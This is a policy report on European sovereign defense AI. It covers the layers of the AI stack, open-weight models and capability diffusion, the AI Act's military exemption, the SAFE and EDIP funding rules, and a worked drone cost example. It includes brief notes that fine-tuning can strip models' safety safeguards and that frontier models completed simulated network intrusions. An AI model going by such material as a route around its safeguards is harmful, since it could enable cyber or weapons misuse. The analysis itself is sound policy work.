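# European Sovereign Defense AI and the Spread of Frontier Capabilities

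## What sovereign defense AI means

Sovereign defense AI is military artificial intelligence that a state, or a group of European states, can run, change and keep using without another government's permission. European governments took up the idea because most of the strongest AI comes from American companies, and American law binds those companies wherever their customers are. In June 2026 the US government used that law to cut foreign users off from two of the most advanced models on the market.

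In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey observe that "sovereign" has come to mean anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers in public purchasing. They therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Brookings, 2026) similarly defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies.

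### The AI stack, from chip to order

Analysts usually divide the AI stack into three layers. The International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn (ICDS, 2026) puts chips, data centers, energy and storage at the bottom, models in the middle, and applications at the top.

Suppose a brigade staff has to find and strike an enemy artillery battery. The officers work in the top layer, using command-and-control software that gathers battlefield data, shows commanders a common picture and passes on their orders. SitaWare, from the Danish company Systematic, is a European example. In 2025 Systematic agreed to link it with the HX-2 strike drones of Helsing, a German defense AI company. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that users of the combined system could compile target lists, write plans and orders, assign drones to targets and prevent collisions in the airspace.

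In a system of this kind, models one layer down do the recognizing and drafting. One model might identify guns in drone video while another summarizes intercepted messages in a paragraph for the staff. Developers train such a model by feeding it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are right.

AI models run on chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized processors working together. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer, and a small image-recognition model fits on a chip inside a drone. France has its own computing hardware for classified work. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered a supercomputer to train and specialize military models. The machine, named Asgard, opened at Mont Valérien outside Paris in September 2025 as the most powerful classified military AI computer in Europe, according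 to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). The ministry presented it as a way to process confidential data under French sovereignty. It bought the machine from the French telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

The Asgard order suggests that foreign control can enter at any layer, including one that a government has paid for and guards with its own soldiers. At the top layer, Europeans worry mostly about Palantir, the American data-analysis company. According to ICDS, the Dutch State Secretary for Defence has called for a fully operational alternative to its software. A British parliamentary report called such dependence an "unacceptable point of weakness".

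At the model layer, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a vendor's usage policy, a routine update or a withdrawal of service can narrow what an armed force can do, even if no government is involved. If a brigade's language model started refusing to summarize targeting reports after an update, the staff would lose a tool in the middle of an operation, and their only remedy would be to call the vendor.

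The bottom layer has the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan does most of the leading-edge manufacturing, and Nvidia of the United States designs the leading AI processors. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes this chain and several points along it where governments can restrict exports. No country in the chain is fully autonomous, including the United States, whose chip designers depend on Asian factories and memory. Full control of the stack is therefore an unrealistic test for any European state. ICDS sets a lower bar for strategic autonomy, requiring either control over all three layers or uninterrupted access to them.

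### Narrow military AI and frontier models

Much of the confusion about military AI comes from using one name for very different software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) ask researchers and policymakers to drop the term where they can and name the system they mean.

One kind of defense AI is narrow software, which does a single job in a drone, a sensor or an electronic-warfare set. An example is last-mile guidance. If enemy jamming breaks the pilot's radio link shortly before a drone hits a vehicle, image-recognition software on board keeps the drone on target. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that does this. The software has to run on very cheap hardware. *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) reports that Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025 for more than $2.6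 billion, which works out to under $600 each.

Training datasets can be small too. South Korea's Hanwha Aerospace trained the targeting software of its Cheongeom anti-tank missile on about 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that kills crews. Narrow systems can still be complex. Helsing's Centaur software has flown a Gripen E fighter in a mock air battle against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. It had learned in simulated combat through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

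The other category is general-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, which armed forces use for analysis, planning and cyber work. "Frontier AI" usually means only the most capable of these models at any given time. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore analyze only frontier models and leave out the specialized tools that security products have used for years. Their main concern is hacking. In a July 2026 assessment by British and American government testers, the strongest closed models completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in six or seven of every ten attempts. The same break-in would take a human expert about twenty hours.

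A frontier model's general ability does not make it good at every military task. Jason Rathje, a former US Air Force acquisitions officer now at the company webAI, told Defense One (2026) that military organizations often need systems tuned to specific jobs such as logistics planning or equipment maintenance. He was speaking as a vendor, but his point is hard to dispute for a drone that must steer itself without any outside connection.

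A single product can contain both kinds of model, so it is safer to apply the distinction to individual models than to whole products. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and other sensor data, uses image recognition to track vehicles and also lets users ask questions in plain English. A European contract for jam-resistant drones may raise serious questions about targeting mistakes, but it does not help anyone hack into a power company.

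### Closed models, open weights and how capabilities travel

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. It can cut off a customer remotely at any time, and its government can order it to. Europeans call this power a kill switch.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open-weight models are less open than open-source ones because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Users can then run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. They can also ignore its license. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

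Users alter such a model mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. An army could fine-tune a general model on its own doctrine, vocabulary and report formats. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of fine-tuning a national model in the single-digit millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened those safeguards by accident.

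In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a stronger model and trains a smaller or weaker one to imitate them. This requires access to the stronger model's outputs but not its weights.

All of these are routes of capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the few who had it first to more states, companies and individuals. Capabilities also spread as time passes. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls more than twentyfold in three years. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

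Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. This attracts defense ministries, because a foreign government cannot switch off their copy, and worries safety researchers, because the developer cannot recall a copy from a criminal.

### Degrees of sovereignty

The least demanding degree of sovereignty is keeping data at home, which cloud companies offer as a setting. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, Amazon and Google let customers limit processing to particular regions, while Anthropic's own setting offered only the United States or the whole world, with finer limits available through cloud platforms. The survey notes that "at home" can refer to the country where the machine stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, or the nationality of the chip vendor. An American-run data center near Frankfurt full of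 Nvidia processors is German only in the first sense. *Sovereign AI* (2025) similarly argues that keeping data in a country, known as data localization, falls short of data sovereignty, which requires legal and physical control over the technology that stores and processes the data.

Operation at home goes further, with the state running the model on machines it controls and with no connection to the supplier. Several European armed forces have begun to do this with models from the French company Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical-infrastructure work. A supplier cannot disable such a system with a kill switch, but the system can become outdated, because a ministry that runs another developer's model depends on that developer for the next one. The best open models are also a burden to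 run because of their size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Sovereignty also involves design authority, the legal and practical right to alter a system without a foreign state's consent. The term comes from arms procurement. Santopinto (2025), in *The Involvement of Third-Country Entities in EU Defence Industrial Policies*, contrasts it with the role of prime contractor. A prime contractor manages the work and delivers the product, but may have no right to swap a part or change the technology. Quotas for European components do not confer that right either. A weapon with 65 percent European content can still contain an American component that brings it under US arms-export rules, and its European makers would then need Washington's authorization to sell it abroad. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), which set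 up an EU loan program for arms purchases, contractors for certain sensitive products should be able to decide on "the definition, adaptation or evolution of the design" without restriction by third countries, and to remove components that carry such restrictions.

The test applies fairly well to AI. A ministry with design authority could fine-tune its targeting model, replace it with another or remove a foreign software module without asking permission. Open weights under a permissive license provide much of this control, but they don't include the training data, so a ministry that finds a flaw may be able to work around it with further training but not learn where it came from.

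The most demanding degree of sovereignty is the ability to train one's own models. European companies already do this for narrow software, using imported chips, but frontier models are prohibitively expensive. Training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. An essay in Lawfare proposes that Europe keep the capacity to build its own model in an emergency, much as arms makers keep spare production lines, without building one now. That would cost less than a full European stack, which the essay cites as estimated to take $300 billion and ten years, but the capacity would be worth keeping only if the engineers stayed in practice.

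### A shared definition that leaves defense out

France and Germany set out a shared definition of digital sovereignty in a joint paper of 17 June 2026, which Germany's digital ministry published with *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). The paper covers digital technology in general and defines sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control it independently and securely, and so to keep the final decision over one's own affairs. It lists six dimensions, including the protection of data, the ability to change suppliers and the resilience of infrastructure. One criterion favors providers whose top holding company is headquartered in the EU.

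The two governments excluded defense and national security. They cited Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and wrote that these fields need a tailored framework. The exclusion is not complete, since one criterion is having enough in-house skill to buy and operate digital systems, particularly key technologies for the security and defense industry. Still, the paper is not binding, and it leaves each defense ministry free to decide how much foreign control it will accept in a targeting system. Two ministries can therefore both call a system sovereign when one has only secured its data and the other can rewrite the code.

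### Three questions for the evidence

One of three claims about the European effort's side effects is that it has caused capability diffusion, meaning that it has spread dangerous capabilities further or faster than they would have spread anyway. Evidence for this claim would be a model that European defense money helped create or release, with abilities that outsiders could not already get from Chinese or American open weights. A European army running a downloaded model is not evidence by itself, because the model was already public.

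Sovereignty can also mean governance leverage, a government's ability to influence how others build, release or restrict frontier AI. The test is whether European capability has changed any decision in Washington, in Beijing or at a leading developer. Evidence would be a release condition, an exemption or a right to test a model that Europeans won because they had an alternative, rather than speeches about autonomy.

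The last is whether safety standards for military AI have split. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* reports that the United States and its allies have never adopted a common foundational standard, and that Washington has moved away from a blueprint for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed in 2024. Because standards were never uniform, a difference today is not enough to show a split. The evidence needs to show whether European and American forces now test and restrict the same kind of system differently, and whether sovereign programs or a change of policy in Washington caused the difference. Chatham House, in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), warns of a separate problem, incompatible national technology stacks. Two armies whose software cannot exchange files can still require the same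 human approval before a strike.

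## 2018 to 2024: shared principles, a legal exemption and the first companies

Between 2018 and 2024 most European governments planned their military AI on the assumption that the Pentagon and American companies would lead the technology and that every ally would use it under the same few principles. According to ICDS, they also assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would comply with those principles. Governments that believed this had little reason to pay for a European alternative or to write detailed rules of their own.

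*Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, ranked the Pentagon as the leader in working out an ethical approach to defense AI. Among US allies, France and Australia had stated their views, Britain and Canada were still forming theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. The ranking is based on public documents, so it may understate what some ministries had worked out in private.

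### NATO's six principles

As NATO (2021) announced, the alliance's defense ministers agreed its first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. In the summary that NATO published, the allies committed themselves to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: allies follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use AI with judgment and care, and a human is clearly responsible for the result.
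- Explainability and traceability: users and reviewers can understand an application well enough and can check its sources and methods.
- Reliability: each application has defined uses, and allies test it for safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can notice unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: allies take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

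Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the principles were similar to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles. It also quoted David van Weel, then the NATO official in charge of emerging technologies, as saying that all 30 allies subscribed to the same democratic values.

The principles are general enough for two armies to meet them in very different ways. Governability, for example, requires a way to deactivate a system, but the text does not specify who must be able to do this or how quickly. NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to supply this detail through toolkits and a certification standard. Under the board's published terms, NATO's own bodies must assess their projects against the principles and comply with the standard once it exists, while national governments may choose whether to use the same tools. NATO's revised 2024 strategy kept the six principles, extended the discussion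 to generative and frontier AI, and called for a network of test centers across the alliance. NATO also wrote in it that using the new technologies as soon as possible was vital.

No procedure therefore existed for checking, on Europe's behalf, whether American weapons followed the principles. Europeans relied on the US government continuing to agree with them, and a later administration sometimes did not.

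### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices and requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain police tools, to manage risks, document their data and pass a conformity assessment before sale. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems insofar as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. An army could therefore receive target analysis from software running in Virginia without bringing that software under the Act.

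The legislators justified the exemption under Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, the national security clause that France and Germany later cited in their definition of digital sovereignty. They also considered public international law the better framework for regulating lethal force.

Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a system can move in and out of the law. Suppose that a company writes software to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs:

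- If the company sells it only to armies, the Act applies to neither the company nor the armies.
- If the company sells it to traffic authorities and an army later buys a copy, the army's use is exempt, with or without modification. The company still has its civilian duties toward the traffic authorities.
- If the army lends its own version to a rescue service after a flood, the Act covers that use, even if the loan is temporary. The rescue service has to make sure that the software complies.
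- If the company markets the software for both purposes from the start, the product falls under the Act and the company must comply. Armies may still use it for military work.

Finabel (2026), an organization that promotes cooperation between European armies, also places such dual-use AI within the Act's scope. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that suppliers with both civilian and military customers will have to build at least two versions, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, since a supplier could sell the compliant version to everyone. It would need a second version only if the army wanted something that the civilian rules forbid or make too expensive.

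Her argument about the wording is stronger. In a 2020 case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. Once a state involves private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. The AI Act exempts private companies too, which arguably contradicts the ruling, and the court could narrow the exemption. The dispute matters most for surveillance, where governments may stretch "national security" to cover ordinary policing or border control, and less for a missile seeker, which is more clearly military.

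Critics worry most about military systems entering civilian life. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that checking a system when it moves into civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defense systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. They can both be right, since a military certificate might show that software finds tanks reliably without showing that it treats civilians fairly.

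The first revision of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), left the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged but postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A military system that moves into police work before December 2027 is subject to the law's outright bans but not yet to the full high-risk requirements.

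### What developers of general-purpose models still owe

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, separately from the systems that people build with it. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while the neighboring exclusions for research mention both systems and models. On a literal reading, a developer still has duties for a model even if its customers are military. A government might answer that the same paragraph preserves its national security powers, whichever organization carries out the work. The question rarely arises for a model that a ministry trains for itself, because the duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market.

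Every such developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that models under a genuinely free and open-source license can be exempt from the documentation duties and the representative requirement, but the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory.

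Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). A cluster of 10,000 processors, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would reach this threshold in under twelve days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

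Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights. Legislators especially wanted early notice of open releases, because corrective measures are harder after a model is released. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

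### A worked case: open weights and secret data

Imagine a French company that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

This is below the threshold for systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would have crossed it.

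The company then publishes the weights under a free license. Doing so in the course of its business places the model on the EU market, even at no charge. The company must have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. If it had crossed the threshold, it would also have to test the model, report incidents and take security measures.

Next, a defense ministry downloads the model and fine-tunes it on two billion tokens of classified intelligence reports, which takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations by the same rule of thumb. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Here that threshold is 2 × 10^24 operations, and the ministry uses less than a thousandth of it. If the ministry did not know the original figure, it could use a third of 10^23 as the threshold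 for an ordinary model, as the law firm Freshfields explains, and would still be well below it. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the ministry can also rely on the national security clause, and it is not supplying the model to anyone.

The ministry now builds the tuned model into software that helps analysts choose targets. Article 2(3) excludes that system entirely. The ministry is still bound by its national law and by international humanitarian law, and its government has promised to follow NATO's principles. Data protection law may also apply to some of the material. Vogiatzoglou argues that this law still covers personal data that private companies, such as internet providers, first collected.

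A hired contractor could do the same tuning under the same exemption, as long as the product served only defense. Selling the model to banks later would place it on the civilian market. If the contractor had also used enough computation to count as a provider, it would then have to document its changes, including the new sources of training data, which would be awkward if those sources were secret. If the ministry lent the targeting software to the police to search for a suspect, the police would have to make that use comply with the Act.

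As long as the model stays inside the ministry, the Act does not require anyone to test the fine-tuned version. The company is responsible for the model it released, and any safety tests it ran were on that model. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so the results may not hold for the fine-tuned version. The ministry decides whether anyone repeats the tests.

### Helsing, Mistral and AMIAD

Three organizations founded in these years later carried much of the European effort. Video-game entrepreneur Torsten Reil, former German defense ministry adviser Gundbert Scherf and machine-learning engineer Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Germany in 2021. They set out to write AI software for the armed forces of democracies, beginning with programs that combine data from cameras, radar and other sensors into one picture for a crew. Later that year, Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment firm put €100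 million into the company. Helsing started with software for other manufacturers' equipment, most of it narrow AI, and announced its own strike drone, the HX-2, in late 2024.

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They wanted a European company that could compete with OpenAI in general-purpose language models, and they promised to publish weights. Mistral was not a defense company, but in September 2023 it released a model with seven billion parameters under a license that lets anyone, including armed forces, use and alter it. Armed forces could run its open models on their own networks, although from early 2024 Mistral kept some of its strongest models closed.

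The French state's own defense AI agency, AMIAD, began work on 1 May 2024 under a decree of 23 April and reports directly to the armed forces minister. In its January 2025 press kit, *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the Ministère des Armées counted more than 400 uses of AI across its services, from ideas to working systems. AMIAD's job was to turn more of them into tools that soldiers have. It had over 100 staff by then and planned to reach 300 by the end of 2026. Its projects included DEMAIA, which alerts the crews of army vehicles when their sights pick up enemy vehicles, and an aiming aid that predicts where a small drone will be when a 20 mm shell arrives.

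The agency also had a political purpose. The ministry wanted France to master these technologies by controlling data, models and computing capacity, so that it would not depend on other powers. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, called for "a conquest of sovereignty". France was therefore already trying to avoid dependence while most of its neighbors still counted on American leadership. The effort drew on American experience, since AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, had helped prepare France's 2018 national AI strategy and then led research projects at Google. *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry profile reprinted by the French intelligence veterans' association AASSDN, describes his career.

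AMIAD also regulates defense AI. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024), its director is the ministry's technical authority on the subject, and its staff can label and certify products. One unit assesses whether the agency's own products conform to requirements. The AI Act likewise lets the developers of most high-risk systems, including most police tools, assess their own products, but those developers also answer to outside regulators. AMIAD's builders and examiners work for the same director, which limits how many people have access to secrets but makes the assessments somewhat less independent.

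### The European Defence Fund

The EU also had its own source of money for military AI, the European Defence Fund. The fund has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third for research and the rest for developing equipment. Each year the Commission agrees a list of topics with the member states and invites proposals. A consortium normally needs at least three companies or institutes from three countries. Outside experts score the bids, and the Commission awards grants. A research grant can cover all of a project's costs, but a prototype usually also needs national money, which defense ministries must commit before work can start.

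The AI projects Besliu lists include FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI that adapts when military data are scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyberattacks on military networks. The German sensor maker Hensoldt takes part in FaRADAI, and the Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN.

Reaching this agreement takes time. The Commission opened the fund's first calls in June 2021, took bids until December and announced the winners in July 2022. It signed the grants around the end of that year, about eighteen months after the calls opened. The winners had written their bids almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mistral published its first model about five months after its founding. A long cycle does little harm to a frigate or radar project and gives countries time to agree on common requirements, but an AI software topic may be out of date before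 the engineers begin work.

The fund has one binding rule on military AI. Its regulation bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike human targets. The rule applies only to projects that take the fund's money, so a government can still pay for such a weapon itself.

The Commission's role also ends with research and development. Its spokesperson told Besliu that the fund "does not go further than that". No EU body tracks what becomes of an AI system after the project closes, which Gambula attributed to constitutional limits on central oversight. Member states decide whether to adopt shared technical standards and whether to buy the resulting systems. Until 2025, they had to fund these purchases almost entirely from their own budgets.

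## 2025: European money with European-content rules

On 5 March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It had already halted arms deliveries after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarreled in front of cameras at the White House on 28 February. Ukrainian forces relied on American intelligence to target their long-range rockets and to warn them of incoming missiles. The satellite company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from a US government service that supplied Maxar's images. The United States resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

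The pause lasted less than a week and did not involve AI models, but European ministries drew a lesson from it that applies to AI. When a supplier withdraws support, a data feed stops the same day, whereas a howitzer keeps firing at least until spare parts run out.

On 6 March, EU leaders agreed that Europe must become "more sovereign, more responsible for its own defence". Later that month, Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defense spending from its borrowing limit. On 27 May, the Council of the European Union adopted the Security Action for Europe (SAFE) loan program. The regulation, which does not name the United States, justifies the program by citing the threat from Russia and "uncertainties stemming from the advent of a geopolitical situation" in which Europe has to provide for its own defense.

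### How the SAFE loans work

SAFE can lend up to €150 billion. The European Commission borrows the money on the capital markets in the EU's name and lends it to governments that request it. A government first submits a plan of what it wants to buy and how the purchases will meet the rules. If the Commission finds the plan acceptable, the Council approves the loan. The government can then receive up to 15 percent of the loan in advance and request further payments twice a year, with evidence of progress, until the end of 2030. It has up to 45 years to repay the loan and normally repays no principal for the first ten.

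These terms most help governments that pay higher interest rates than the EU does. Agence Europe's *European Commission recognises that main challenge for SAFE will be to make it a truly European instrument* reported that Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to join group purchases without taking loans. All four can borrow cheaply on their own.

Borrowers normally have to buy jointly with at least one other country, which can be an EU member, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Contracts that a single country signed by 30 May 2026 also qualify, provided the country tries to open them to others. Purchases are free of value-added tax, and because the regulation treats them as urgent, a ministry can negotiate with a chosen supplier without publishing a contract notice. This saves months but makes it harder for small companies to learn that a ministry is buying.

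The first round ended in October 2026 with a loan to Hungary (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026). Some governments had wanted less than expected, so the Commission offered the remaining €21.3 billion in a second call and told applicants to prioritize air defense, drones and ammunition (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). Nine countries asked for just over €12.1 billion, about a quarter of it for cooperation with Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan*, 2026). If the Commission grants all of it, about €9 billion will be left.

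One reason may be that even a cheap loan adds to a country's debt. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in June that governments on the EU's eastern flank wanted a successor program to pay grants instead. Payments have also been slow. France received the first €2.3 billion of its €15 billion on 4 December 2026 (European Commission, *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument*, 2026), eighteen months into the program.

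### What SAFE counts as European

A supplier must have its seat and its management in the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no outside state or company may control it. Control means decisive influence, so an American fund with a minority stake does not disqualify a German start-up. An American company's European subsidiary can also take part if it has passed investment screening or its host country verifies guarantees that the parent cannot block deliveries or see classified information.

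These conditions also apply to subcontractors, but only those that provide a critical and unique input, receive at least 15 percent of the contract's value and need access to classified information. A subcontractor that meets all three criteria but is based outside Europe may still receive up to 35 percent if it already worked with the contractor or if the contractor promises to study a European replacement within two years.

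Components from outside the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may make up at most 35 percent of the estimated cost of a product's components. No component may come from a country that "contravenes the security and defence interests" of the EU. The regulation does not list these countries or define "component".

SAFE sorts purchases into two categories and applies a stricter test, design authority, to the second. Category one includes ammunition, missiles, artillery, cyber tools and small drones (NATO class 1, under 150 kilograms). Category two includes air defense, larger drones, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence. Under the design authority test, the contractor must be free to change the design and replace restricted components without foreign consent. The Council applied this test to technologies that are not widely available in Europe and would be difficult to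 replace on a large scale.

AI therefore faces the tougher rule, but only when a ministry buys it as AI. The regulation does not explain how to classify a small drone bought mainly for its software. A ministry that bought targeting software separately would have to make sure the contractor could rewrite it. If it bought the same software inside a 12-kilogram drone, it could probably treat the whole purchase as category one and skip that check.

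Buyers can also get around the test because it applies only to "defence products", which roughly means goods made or adapted for military use. SAFE pays for ordinary goods that an army needs too, and for these the buying governments only have to write their own "appropriate eligibility conditions". An off-the-shelf language model for staff work could fall into this group.

### The grant program and its common projects

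The European Defence Industry Programme, or EDIP, is much smaller. The regulation that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in December 2025 provides €1.2 billion until the end of 2027, plus €300 million to rebuild Ukraine's arms industry. EDIP's grants cover costs related to weapons, such as building a new production line, the extra work of buying jointly, or adapting a civilian product for military use, but not the weapons themselves. The regulation also allows for a fund that lends to or takes shares in smaller defense companies, including start-ups.

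EDIP has the same 35 percent limit as SAFE, but its main rules count Ukrainian components as foreign, while SAFE counts them as European. EDIP also applies the design-authority test to every product it supports. Only makers of ammunition and missiles can receive funding before they pass the test, and only if the foreign party that holds the restrictions makes a binding promise to lift them by the end of 2033.

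Like the European Defence Fund, EDIP has a rule on autonomous weapons. EDIP cannot fund lethal systems that operate outside a responsible chain of human command or that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. SAFE, which has a hundred times as much money, has no such rule, though its preamble leaves existing international law in place.

EDIP sets up a catalogue of European defense products, a modest provision that could help buyers because each entry must state whether the maker holds design authority. Companies join voluntarily, so buyers can't infer anything from a product's absence, but ministries will be able to compare the products that are listed.

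EDIP can also support "European defence projects of common interest", large joint projects with at least four member states. Governments put forward nine, of which five met the criteria, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026). The Council approved those five in September 2026. The most relevant to AI is DECODER, a drone and counter-drone project that every EU member except Malta has joined, along with Norway and Ukraine. The plan is for joint purchases, more factory capacity and a network of test centers, at a cost of €3.5 to 5 billion by 2033.

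The Commission turned down four projects for now because their aims were unclear or their plans immature. They included Arcadia, a French-backed command-and-control project, and a European defense data space for AI. The Commission said EDIP might still pay to develop the four projects further.

The five approved projects share €325 million of EDIP money, according to Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026). Even all of it would cover less than a tenth of DECODER's budget. The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026) described the grants as support for starting the projects, with more money possible from a planned EU competitiveness fund. National governments will have to pay for nearly everything else.

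### One drone, two tests

Suppose a European company builds a small strike drone from parts that cost it €20,000:

- airframe, motors and battery, from Europe: €9,500
- warhead and fuze, from Europe: €4,500
- camera and radio, from Europe: €3,000
- processor, from the United States: €2,400
- license for the image-recognition model, from an American company: €600

The foreign parts cost €3,000, which is 15 percent of the total. The drone is 85 percent European and passes the content test easily. Small changes to the parts list give different results:

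| Version of the drone | Foreign share under SAFE | Foreign share under EDIP |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 15% (passes) | 15% (passes) |
| The model is a free open-weight download | 12.4% (passes) | 12.4% (passes) |
| Motors and battery, worth €5,000, come from Asia | 40% (fails) | 40% (fails) |
| The warhead and fuze come from Ukraine | 15% (passes) | 37.5% (fails) |

Suppose the American license forbids retraining the model without the vendor's consent. If an army finds that the drone mistakes a new Russian vehicle for a truck, its engineers have to ask a company in California before they can correct the model, even though they have the images they need.

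Under SAFE, the foreign ban on retraining makes no difference, because the drone is small and the design-authority test does not apply. If the drone weighed 200 kilograms, the test would apply, and the result would depend on how strictly a ministry read it. The contractor must be free to decide on the "adaptation and evolution" of the design, and the ban takes away part of that freedom, but the contractor might answer that it can always replace the model. The same question would arise under EDIP even for the small drone, so a drone that qualifies for SAFE money might not qualify for an EDIP grant.

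The processor is less of a problem. The American chip probably meets the rules as long as the company is legally free to replace it with a different one, even if US export law limits where the finished drone can be sold.

Both programs test whether a contractor has the legal authority to make a change, but not whether it has the ability. A company may have every right to replace the model but lack the labeled images, engineers or test range to do it within a year. Neither regulation requires a contractor to show that it has ever replaced a model.

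### What a share of cost misses about software

The content rule measures money, and the price of software has little to do with how much a weapon depends on it. In the example, the model decides what the drone hits but accounts for 3 percent of the cost. The vendor would have to charge about €6,750 per drone for it before the American share passed 35 percent. Asian motors and batteries would disqualify the drone, although the maker could replace them far more easily than it could replace the model.

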